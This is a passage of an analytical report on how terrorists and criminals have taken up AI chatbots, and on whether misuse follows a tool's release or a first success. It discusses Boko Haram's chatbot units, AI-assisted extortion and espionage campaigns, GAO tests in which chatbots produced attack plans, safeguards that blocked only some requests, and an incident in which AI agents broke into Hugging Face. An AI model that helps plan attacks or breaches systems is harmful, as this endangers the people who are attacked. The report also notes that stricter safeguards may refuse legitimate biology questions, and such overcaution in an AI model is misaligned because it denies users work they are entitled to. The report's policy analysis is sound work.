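Both sets of figures can be right, because VulnCheck covers many minor flaws and measures from publication, while Google measures from the fix. A few extreme cases can also shift an average. If attackers use nine flaws ten days after their fixes and a tenth flaw 160 days before its fix, the average is minus 7 days, although nine of the ten attacks came after the fix. The negative average shows that somebody often exploits a flaw before it is fixed, but it doesn't measure how many others follow.

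Other groups do quickly follow the first to use a flaw. According to Mandiant, at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the company fixed it in July 2025, and three more used it afterwards. Several groups also used a flaw in SAP's business software before SAP fixed it in April, and suspected Chinese espionage groups started using it later.

Hackers have a reason to go first that drone users mostly lack. When one group successfully uses a software flaw, the manufacturer often notices and repairs it, so groups that wait for proof find fewer vulnerable computers. Islamic State's videos did not stop other groups' drones from working. Groups that can write or buy a new exploit therefore gain by using it early. Bilge and Dumitras cite prices from $5,000 to $250,000 for an undisclosed flaw in 2012, which a successful extortion group could afford. Criminals without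 that money or skill can still use exploits that others have released to attack owners who are slow to install fixes.

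## Has AI misuse so far followed availability or demonstration?

Criminals who can't write an exploit have to wait for somebody to release one, but almost anyone could use ChatGPT as soon as the American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The program was free and answered questions in ordinary language. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports that it reached 100 million users faster than any earlier consumer application. Drones and narco-submarines have no starting date as definite as ChatGPT's release.

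The date of the first success depends on what the user wanted. Supporters of both Islamic State and al-Qaeda were making propaganda pictures with AI in 2023. For chatbots as an aid to attacks, the five dates are:

- *Available:* 30 November 2022.
- *First tried by a non-state actor:* by 2023, or 6 December 2022 if a supporter's question about founding a caliphate counts.
- *First successful:* by 2024, if former members of Boko Haram are right about how chatbots helped them.
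- *Taken up by a second group:* by mid-2025 at the latest, since members of both rival Boko Haram factions describe using them.
- *In common use:* perhaps 2025 for attackers acting alone, and unknown for organised groups.

### The first week

On 6 December 2022, a frequent user of a chat server run by Islamic State posted that he had asked ChatGPT how best to establish the caliphate. He thought ChatGPT was "smarter than most activists", according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. The answer he shared was more a guide to political organising than a plan of attack. According to MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors jihadist media, it covered finding core supporters, writing a political programme, taking territory and setting up institutions. Within two weeks of his post, other supporters were showing interest in a second AI tool.

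The availability hypothesis predicts an early attempt of this kind, with no success to copy. But the speed of that attempt is weak evidence about the typical supporter, because so many people could have gone first. In the Bass model, the average wait for a first adopter among N people is about 1/(Np), where p is the rate at which each person adopts without an example. GNET counted more than 10,800 users on one Islamic State server in 2025. If 10,000 people could have tried ChatGPT and the first did so after six days, p would be about 0.6 per cent a year. Somebody would still have tried it within a week even if most were quite slow to do so without an example.

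Jaswant Singh Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Combating Terrorism Center recounts that he had talked to an AI "girlfriend" about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. Confiding in a chatbot offers an attacker a different kind of help from technical advice. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), an interview study, one participant described chatbots that were built to be supportive and ended up encouraging people to carry out attacks.

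In March 2023, supporters read in a channel on the Islamic State server that many hackers were already using ChatGPT to write malicious software (MEMRI's *ISIS Supporters Chatter About Hackers Using ChatGPT To Build Malware* (2023)). This claim that others had succeeded came more than three months after the first supporter had tried ChatGPT himself.

### What former Boko Haram members described

Most of what is publicly known about how members of an armed group use chatbots comes from one study. Antonia Juelich, a University of Cambridge researcher who has studied Boko Haram for almost a decade, published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* in July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both ISWAP and its rival JAS and included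 mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports.

Former ISWAP members said foreign trainers, some of them linked to Islamic State, visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. One session was attended by 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes members crowding round a big screen while visitors they called "the white guys" taught them to use chatbots. One former commander said he had never seen OpenAI's logo before. The trainers also provided laptops and accounts, and kept helping after they left. JAS members said they had received training too, through different jihadist contacts.

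Both factions then created special units to question the chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. Each unit had five to 20 people, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent questions up the chain of command and got answers back the same way. Juelich says this is because the leaders don't trust their foot soldiers, which is also why they restrict phones and the internet (Byman, Bacon and Juelich (2026), in *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast).

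The members named six chatbots, among them ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. They commonly used chatbots to identify captured weapons and learn how to maintain them. Previously, commanders had to ask Islamic State's experts and wait for a reply or a visit. The units also asked for help with logistics, secrecy and working out why an attack had failed. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Others said chatbots had helped them make more powerful explosives and arm drones. The companies' safeguards stopped some of these requests but not all.

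In the best-known story, ISWAP members wanted to cross the trenches that the Nigerian army had dug around its bases. They had seen motorcycles jump over obstacles in a film and asked a chatbot how to do it. After much practice they could clear the trenches, a former member says in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The chatbot may have explained the jump well, but the riders still had to acquire the tacit knowledge through practice.

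One commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But other members described deaths during explosives experiments that had apparently followed a chatbot's instructions. Juelich does not know whether the instructions were wrong or the men made a mistake. Members also complained of false answers and felt they had too few skilled people to get the most out of the tools.

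### How much weight the study can bear

All of this is self-reported. The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and Juelich doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. A commander who has just lost 60 of 200 men could decide to send fewer without AI's advice. ISWAP was also receiving human instructors and experimenting with drones in the same years, so its results could have improved for several reasons. Former members may give AI too much of the credit because it was new and striking.

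The evidence is stronger for the basic claim that both factions organised themselves to use chatbots. Members of the two rival factions, who had different trainers, gave similar accounts. Juelich interviewed each person about twice on average, so she could return to doubtful points. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own work (France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026)).

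Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while France 24 dates the last ones to mid-2025. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, gives summer 2025 and early 2026, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the same years. This report uses her dates. The earlier dates are probably when the events described in the interviews happened, since she said on the podcast that the interviews cover 2023 to about mid-2025. According to eNCA, only one interviewee could describe AI use in 2025. The study therefore relies mostly on people's memories, a year or more later, of chatbots that are now two or three years old.

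### Did the trainers bring proof or access?

ChatGPT was only nominally available to ISWAP in November 2022, since many of its fighters weren't allowed phones. The visitors brought equipment, accounts and skill, and demonstrated the chatbots on a screen as they taught. ISWAP got access, proof and teaching at the same time, so we can't tell from its case which of them mattered.

The trainers' own behaviour is better evidence, because they were teaching the use of chatbots in about 2023, before any publicly known attack had succeeded with a chatbot's help. Islamic State's Afghan branch reportedly ran AI courses for its propaganda staff from the same year. Somebody in the Islamic State network had evidently decided that the tools were worth spreading before any similar group had succeeded with them, or at least before any success that outsiders know of. If so, Islamic State was a first adopter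 and ISWAP an imitator that it trained, as Hezbollah had trained al-Qaeda.

Chatbots also replaced some of the teaching that used to come through such networks. Commanders no longer had to wait for an expert to identify a captured weapon, though they still needed experts to teach them how to use the chatbots.

Analysts working from public material had seen little of this. In June 2025 a GNET article described AI use by African terrorist groups as emerging and unsophisticated, and mentioned that ISWAP used AI to edit videos and written messages. That September, Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, looked for reasons for a "relatively slow adoption rate". If Juelich's interviewees are right, both factions had already been consulting chatbots about weapons and tactics for some time. Unlike a drone strike, which leaves wreckage and witnesses, a question typed in a camp leaves nothing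 that an outsider can see, so the first known uses of AI may be much later than the first real ones.

### Cautious groups and quick ones

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in the same month as Juelich's study, restated the conservatism thesis for AI. Groups usually adopt technologies that are already on sale, in wide public use, or proven by states and industry. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. CSIS adds that a failed experiment can expose a group's whole network. It therefore expects AI's effects to be cumulative, and greatest in propaganda, recruitment and support work.

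CSIS and Juelich disagree less than they seem to. Chatbots were on sale and in wide public use within months of their release, so a group could be as cautious as CSIS describes and still adopt one quickly. But because CSIS's list requires only availability or proof, almost any adoption of a consumer product would fit it. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's account of lethal technologies is more specific. According to the Hudson Institute's summary, she thinks violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to conceal and sold off the shelf. Chatbots fit that description well, and it doesn't require anyone to have used the technology successfully first.

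The main dispute is over how much the tools help. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, puts the typical improvement at 5 to 10 per cent in some activities of some groups, perhaps 20 at most. Her figures are impressions rather than measurements. Juelich agrees that the gains so far are mostly in efficiency, but she thinks they can add up until a group solves a problem it couldn't solve before. Her example is ISWAP's armed drones, though she notes that the group also had foreign help and the internet.

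Bacon's evidence from Somalia shows that availability isn't enough. Al-Shabaab can use the same chatbots as ISWAP but appears to be behind in adopting them. American airstrikes have made it wary of phones and the internet, and it is busy absorbing drone skills that members learned from the Houthis in Yemen. Bacon doubts that any organisation can easily adopt two new technologies at once. ISWAP seems to have done so, but the members interviewed saw AI partly as a way to get the drones working.

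Harmouch, writing in Asia Times, finds that of the two main jihadist movements, Islamic State has been quick to take up AI and al-Qaeda more deliberate. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Islamic State's supporters circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. In June 2025 Islamic State's Afghan branch published an article calling AI literacy a religious duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the religious label after other jihadists reportedly ridiculed it. A pro-al-Qaeda outlet spent part of 2025 translating Western essays on whether AI changes the nature of war.

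The two movements differ more clearly in what they write about AI than in when they use it. By Harmouch's own dates, supporters of both were producing AI images in 2023, and an al-Qaeda-linked group published a guide to chatbots in 2024. Indian investigators allege that the cell behind a car bombing that killed 11 people in Delhi in November 2025 used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. They associate the cell with al-Qaeda's South Asian branch.

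### Attackers who acted alone

On 1 January 2025, a serving American soldier blew up a Tesla outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and that this was the first such case they knew of on American soil. In May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in California after consulting an AI program, according to the FBI. A teenager who stabbed three girls at a Finnish school that month had reportedly used ChatGPT to prepare. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* also mentions cases in Canada and Israel.

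Such lists can exaggerate AI's role. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a MEMRI report that includes the man who drove into a crowd in New Orleans, also on 1 January, and killed 14 people. He had surveyed the street beforehand with smart glasses. These may contain an AI assistant, but filming a street doesn't require one. The Las Vegas bomber had served in the special forces, so it's unclear how much a chatbot could have added to what he knew.

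Broekaert and Webber found a notable rise in 2025 in attacks and plots that involved AI. Imitation of the Las Vegas case, which was world news, may have contributed, but so may the wider use of chatbots. OpenAI reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. If would-be attackers took up chatbots at the same rate as everyone else, the number of plots involving ChatGPT would have grown to about 2.7 times its earlier level over those months without any imitation. Detectives have also learned to check suspects' chat histories, so they now find uses they would once have missed.

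Imitation is easier to see online, where supporters show one another how to use the tools. When one Islamic State supporter posted an AI-generated video in 2025, another praised it the same day and welcomed the spread of such tools. DW reported in July 2026 that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, had seen extremists share prompts and whole conversations and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These people no longer question whether the technology works and are teaching one another to use it better.

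### Cloned voices and criminal chatbots

Voice-cloning fraud is a better test than chatbot misuse, because the first famous success came years before the technology was cheap and easy to use. In 2019, fraudsters persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000 by imitating his German boss's voice. The company's insurer believed they had used AI, and newspapers around the world reported it. There were still few well-documented cases over the next three years.

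In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a service that could copy a voice cheaply from a short recording. Within days people were using it to fake celebrities' voices, and in March the US Federal Trade Commission warned the public about fraudsters who imitated relatives in trouble. Early in 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes. If fraudsters had only been waiting for a success, these frauds should have spread after the one in 2019, so this sequence favours the availability hypothesis. The evidence is weak, though, because victims can seldom tell a cloned voice from a good impression, and a public warning doesn't show how many cases there were.

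The trade in criminal chatbots began in mid-2023, when a seller advertised WormGPT as a chatbot without the usual restrictions. A rival called FraudGPT appeared within weeks. WormGPT's maker closed it that August after it attracted publicity, but other sellers kept using the name. These suppliers were imitating each other, having seen that the idea could bring in money or at least attention. It is less clear that their customers benefited much, since security researchers found that some of these products were ordinary chatbots under another name and others were swindles. Criminals had been discussing ChatGPT on their forums since December 2022, so they hadn't waited for a specialised product.

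Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed a more ambitious case in August 2025. One criminal had used its programming assistant to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Groups such as Cl0p had already shown that stealing data and threatening to publish it could make money, and millions of programmers had shown that the assistant worked. The criminal combined this method with the assistant, much as Islamic State had combined the idea of an armed drone with a hobbyist's quadcopter.

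In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, in which Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The company attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, so it is not non-state adoption, but it could show criminals that such attacks can work. The campaign is very unlikely to have copied the extortion case, because Anthropic detected it in mid-September, less than three weeks after publishing its August report.

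It is much harder to tell whether criminals have since copied either campaign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe what attackers did with their products, but they seldom learn from a criminal's requests where the idea came from. The attacker who Google believes used AI to develop a zero-day exploit could have got the idea from Anthropic's disclosures or from programmers who routinely use AI to write code. The models have also improved greatly since 2025, so more automated crime would be likely even if no criminal had read about the earlier cases. Copying would be easier to recognise if attackers reused a distinctive detail of a case soon after it was published.

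### What chatbots will answer

Tests of chatbots are sometimes wrongly cited as evidence of terrorism. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with extremists, tested models with prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. The models refused 57 per cent of the time, according to ASIS.

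These results bear on availability because they suggest that an ordinary person could still get some kind of help in 2026. That matters because the companies replied to Juelich's study by saying that their safeguards had improved since the period she covered. But investigators wrote the prompts, so the results can't show how many terrorists ask such questions or what they do with the answers. An answer can also be wrong or useless, so the remaining 43 per cent of responses would not all have helped an attacker. And somebody still has to carry out a plan that looks viable to an auditor, a step at which Aum Shinrikyo and many better-run groups have failed.

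Tests can also understate how useful a chatbot is to an armed group. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still help the group a great deal with translation, vehicle repairs and supplies, and few tests would count that as a failure.

Publishing such tests may itself encourage attackers. In March 2023 the executive director of MEMRI argued that media coverage of AI's dark side was inspiring terrorist groups, an argument that recalls Zawahiri's remark about warnings of biological weapons. The GAO's report that four famous chatbots will plan an attack is a kind of demonstration, and would-be attackers may well believe it because of its source. But it can't explain the early cases, because Islamic State's trainers were at work about three years before it was published.

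### Had ordinary users already proved it?

Ordinary chatbot users proved much more to would-be attackers than drone hobbyists had, because Boko Haram wanted much of the same help as everyone else. A mechanic who gets good advice about an engine has shown that a fighter can get it too. Almost as soon as chatbots were released, anyone with an internet connection could see civilians using them successfully for translation, repairs, planning and computer code. The demonstration hypothesis could therefore be consistent with the speed of AI adoption if ordinary users count as "others", but only in a weak form, since nearly every popular product would then count as proved almost as soon as it was released.

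Militants also had little need to wait for others to prove AI useful, because they could try it at little or no cost and stop if it disappointed them. Euronews' *IS and other extremist groups use AI to produce fake content* (2025) reports that militant groups began using AI as soon as programs like ChatGPT were widely accessible, and that they were still experimenting without being sure what to do with it. That would be odd behaviour for groups that were waiting to see results first.

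Acting on the answers was harder than getting them, as the deaths in ISWAP's training show. Civilian proof is weakest for uses that ordinary people don't have, above all weapons. Boko Haram's members had to find out for themselves whether a chatbot's advice on explosives was any good. Some told Juelich that the leadership had discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach, and had argued about releasing such a weapon rather than acquiring it. The closest thing to civilian proof for biological weapons comes from science, where Juelich cites studies in which AI outperformed human experts on some virology tasks. But a group would also need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and a correct answer from an AI doesn't show that the group could manage without them.

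## When does the risk of AI misuse rise?

If misuse follows availability, the risk from AI rises when a company releases a more capable model, when a developer publishes one for anyone to download, or when the price of using one falls. If attackers wait for a demonstration, those events change the risk little, and it jumps after someone visibly succeeds. A government that accepts the first forecast has to prepare before a release, while one that accepts the second can wait, provided it notices the first success and responds before others imitate it.

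Publishing a model is the hardest of these steps to reverse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards. But anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model (the numbers it learned in training) and run it privately. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can then remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. In the institute's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a long simulated attack on a computer network. The attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

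### An early test

The models of 2026 tested the availability forecast. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The company warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe. By the autumn Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, considered about as capable. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that the warnings were in effect a prediction that looked likely to fail.

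Researchers then disclosed a large number of critical software flaws during "Black October", and reports of hacking increased. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He had written that the world would have been "fine" if Mythos had leaked, and he now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive overhaul of how the industry handles software.

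October's events don't settle the question. The most serious flaw was in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. Its discovery is therefore little evidence about open weights. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) treats the month's incidents as a sign that AI has given attackers an edge. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen both state and criminal groups use AI more, but such a general rise is hard to trace to one model's release. A month is also a short test, since the BlueKeep attacks took about two months to appear even with a finished tool available.

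### When the first success is the disaster

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as follows:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The same formula applies to ordinary crime, where the attempt rate matters most. One call with a cloned voice may cost a family its savings, but national losses become serious only when thousands of criminals make such calls. Banks and police therefore get a warning from the early cases before most of the damage occurs. If the criminals are copying one another, a quick response to the first successes can prevent many of the later ones.

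A deliberately started epidemic or an attack that cut off a country's electricity for weeks would do its damage in one event. A response aimed at any imitators would come too late for the first victims.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose 200 groups are able to attempt such an attack. Each has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of trying it, although nobody has proved that it works, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. Over ten years, the chance of at least one success is

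1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.05)^2000 = 39%

where 2,000 is the number of groups multiplied by the number of years. If an AI tool raises the success rate to 20 per cent, the chance rises to 86 per cent. Nobody in this example imitates anybody.

Now suppose that the first success makes every group ten times as likely to try:

| Success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten years | Average number of successes without imitation | Average number with imitation |
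|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 0.5 | about 1.5 |
| 20% | 86% | 2 | about 12 |

Imitation greatly increases the number of attacks, which is what matters for fraud. But it doesn't affect the chance of a first success, because there is nothing yet to imitate. Even if nearly every group waited for proof, the risk of a single catastrophic attack would still rise as soon as the tool became available.

More frequent attempts would have the same effect. If each group's yearly chance of trying rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent and the success rate stayed at 5 per cent, the result would again be 86 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is likely to raise both the attempt rate and the success rate. They are less sure about severity, because AI can help with a plan but major physical barriers to carrying it out remain. They stress that they are judging the direction of these changes, not their size.

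A better tool also means less warning, because fewer attempts fail before one succeeds. If the tool raises the success rate from 5 to 20 per cent, the average number of failures before a success falls from 19 to four. The 200 groups together make about one attempt a year, so the average wait for a success falls from 20 years to five.

The result depends heavily on how many groups could make the attempt. With 20 able groups instead of 200, the two chances fall to about 5 and 18 per cent. The result depends much less on how the attempts are divided among them. If one obsessive group made an attempt every year and the other 199 never did, the chance of a success in ten years would be 40 per cent, almost the same as before. Stopping a single group like Aum Shinrikyo could therefore remove most of the danger.

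### Does AI make proof less necessary?

Groups have most reason to wait for others to prove a technology when their own trials would be expensive or dangerous. AI can make some trials cheap, especially in software, where an attacker can find out whether an exploit works by testing it privately on a copy of the target program. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes how its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

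Advice from AI might also partly replace the proof that others provide. A group that asks detailed questions about a plan and gets sensible answers may feel confident enough to try it. In the Bass model, AI would then raise p, the rate at which groups act without an example. But a confident answer can be wrong, as Boko Haram's members complained. Good advice could also discourage a group. Aum's leaders rarely heard an honest assessment of their biological programme, and a chatbot might have given them one.

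The main reply is that attackers usually lack more than information. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge. Kempkey and colleagues make a similar point about war zones, where fighters learn to use a technology under real conditions. They write that human skill has so far spread from these places, but AI knowledge has not. ISWAP needed trainers and special units before chatbots were much use to it. Motive matters too, since few terrorists have tried even the simple poisons within their reach.

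These limits are much weaker in hacking, which needs no laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. A criminal with such a tool would need fewer skilled colleagues. Lambert cautions that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, but this objection is weaker if a model can carry out several of the steps. In biology, even perfect advice would leave somebody with months of practical work. AI is therefore likely to reduce the need for others to prove a technology first sooner in hacking than in biological attacks, which is somewhat reassuring because a biological attack could do more harm.

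### Safeguards before misuse

Leading AI companies decide when to introduce some of their strictest safeguards based on what a model can do, without waiting for anyone to misuse it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it designed to resist sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these stronger protections, but its policy at the time required them if a model reached a danger threshold or if the company couldn't yet say that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them in anticipation of future models, when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require them.

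The rule treats uncertainty as a reason to act. That makes sense if the availability hypothesis is right, since the first dangerous use could come soon after the first dangerous model. The drawback is that some models will have protections they don't need, and may refuse legitimate questions from biologists.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for its forthcoming Astra model. It had rated earlier models "High", one level lower. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

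By the time OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. The rating didn't prevent a wide release, but it changed the terms. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. Before the release, it had also said that advanced cybersecurity work would be open only to a group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

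Such ratings apply only to the company's own models. If another developer publishes an equally capable model, attackers can use that one without the safeguards. The White House's voluntary framework had a similar gap in August 2026. It reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

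### How long before others catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a dangerous ability should appear at the largest companies first and spread later. In their model, performance is

p = f(i)

where i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, and f rises over time as chips and methods improve. This has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders stay ahead.

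The cost of training an AI model can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, about 200 times less. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $500,000 four years later. Larger models may not get cheaper as fast. But attackers don't have to wait for training costs to fall if a developer publishes the model's weights.

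Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, calls the time between the first models gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available an *adaptation buffer*. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic, but thinks that trying to keep the necessary models from spreading indefinitely would fail, because it would mean controlling a fixed level of ability that keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

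She proposes using the buffer to prepare instead. Operators of power grids could improve their security, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by recognising a coming danger earlier, for example through uplift trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had also argued that restricting the technology becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should work to reduce the harm from abilities that have already spread.

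Several researchers have estimated how much time this leaves by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry makes a similar comparison for Epoch AI using only hacking tests. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 sets of tests, some of them private, so developers can't see the questions in advance.

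| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo (US) | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | General | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
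| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers may have trained their models on material from the public ones. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 was significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The buffer may also be longer than the table suggests because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. But outsiders can use that extra time only if the companies tell them what is coming.

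Dangerous abilities still spread when downloadable models stay a steady distance behind closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap in hacking ability has broadly held since July. Over the same period, the hacking ability of models anyone could download rose to about the level that the best closed models had reached in June. Half a year may be enough to repair known flaws in widely used software, but it is unlikely to be enough to retrain the staff of every hospital or build vaccine factories. Toner accepts that the delay could prove too short, and is pessimistic about how society would cope if several new dangers arrived within a few years.

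### Should governments wait for misuse?

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose heavy restrictions based on harm that hasn't happened yet, because the harm may never come or may take an unexpected form. The restrictions also fall on companies and law-abiding users instead of attackers. To work for long, they would have to cover open-weight models and perhaps require a licence for each release. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each new technology would expand these government powers.

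They give two examples from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The American government also restricted encryption software because criminals could use it, and that software later made online banking possible. The history of chemical and biological terrorism supports their caution, since many experts expected a mass-casualty attack within ten years of the Tokyo attack, and it never came.

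Waiting has another advantage for common crimes. A government that acts on a forecast may prepare for the wrong fraud. After the first cases, a bank can see which victims criminals choose and where the defences fail, and spend its money where it will help.

For a catastrophic attack, however, a period without a success is very weak evidence of how often attempts succeed. In the invented example, the probability of a year without a success is 95 per cent if 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and 82 per cent if 20 per cent do. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would need about 15 years without a success to favour the lower rate by ten to one. If the higher rate were correct, the chance of a disaster during those years would be 95 per cent.

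The public also tends to learn of misuse late. Boko Haram's factions had been consulting chatbots for perhaps three years before Juelich published her interviews. A developer that relies on such evidence to decide whether to publish a model's weights could publish them before the evidence appears.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay now for better security in schools, hospitals and power grids, and for tighter checks on biological materials. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They disagree with supporters of stricter controls mostly about whether to hold models back as well, and for how long.

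Holding a model back also hurts defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A critic quoted by The Next Web replied that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both points are fair. A short delay is easiest to justify when the model could contribute to a catastrophic attack and defenders have specific work to finish before its release, since a delay without such work only postpones the danger.

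### Which signs to watch

For fraud and routine hacking, the most useful signs of rising risk are successes that other criminals can see, followed by sellers, tutorials and reused code. Popularity alone is a poor sign, as the Flipper Zero showed, so someone has to check whether the methods shown in popular videos work.

For catastrophic attacks, the first success is too late to serve as a warning. Governments can watch for open-weight models that pass a fixed level of ability, for falling prices, and for uplift trials in which beginners complete tasks that used to require experts. Failed attempts can also serve as warnings if they are investigated. Japanese police took samples after Aum's anthrax releases, but nobody tested them until years later. If unconnected groups made more failed attempts and came closer to succeeding each time, both the attempt rate and the success rate would probably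 be rising.

### After a first success

Governments have to respond quickly to stop imitators. Hijackers who copied a success typically acted within six to nine weeks. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021, according to figures cited by Kempkey and colleagues. A government that starts planning after the first attack will probably be too late to stop much of the imitation, so it needs to choose its measures beforehand. Removing the weakness that attackers exploit has worked better than discouraging them, as with immobilisers in Canadian cars.

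Investigators should also quickly find out whether the attacker had special training or access that others lack, as the scientist blamed for the anthrax letters did. If not, it is safer to assume that other people can already repeat the attack.

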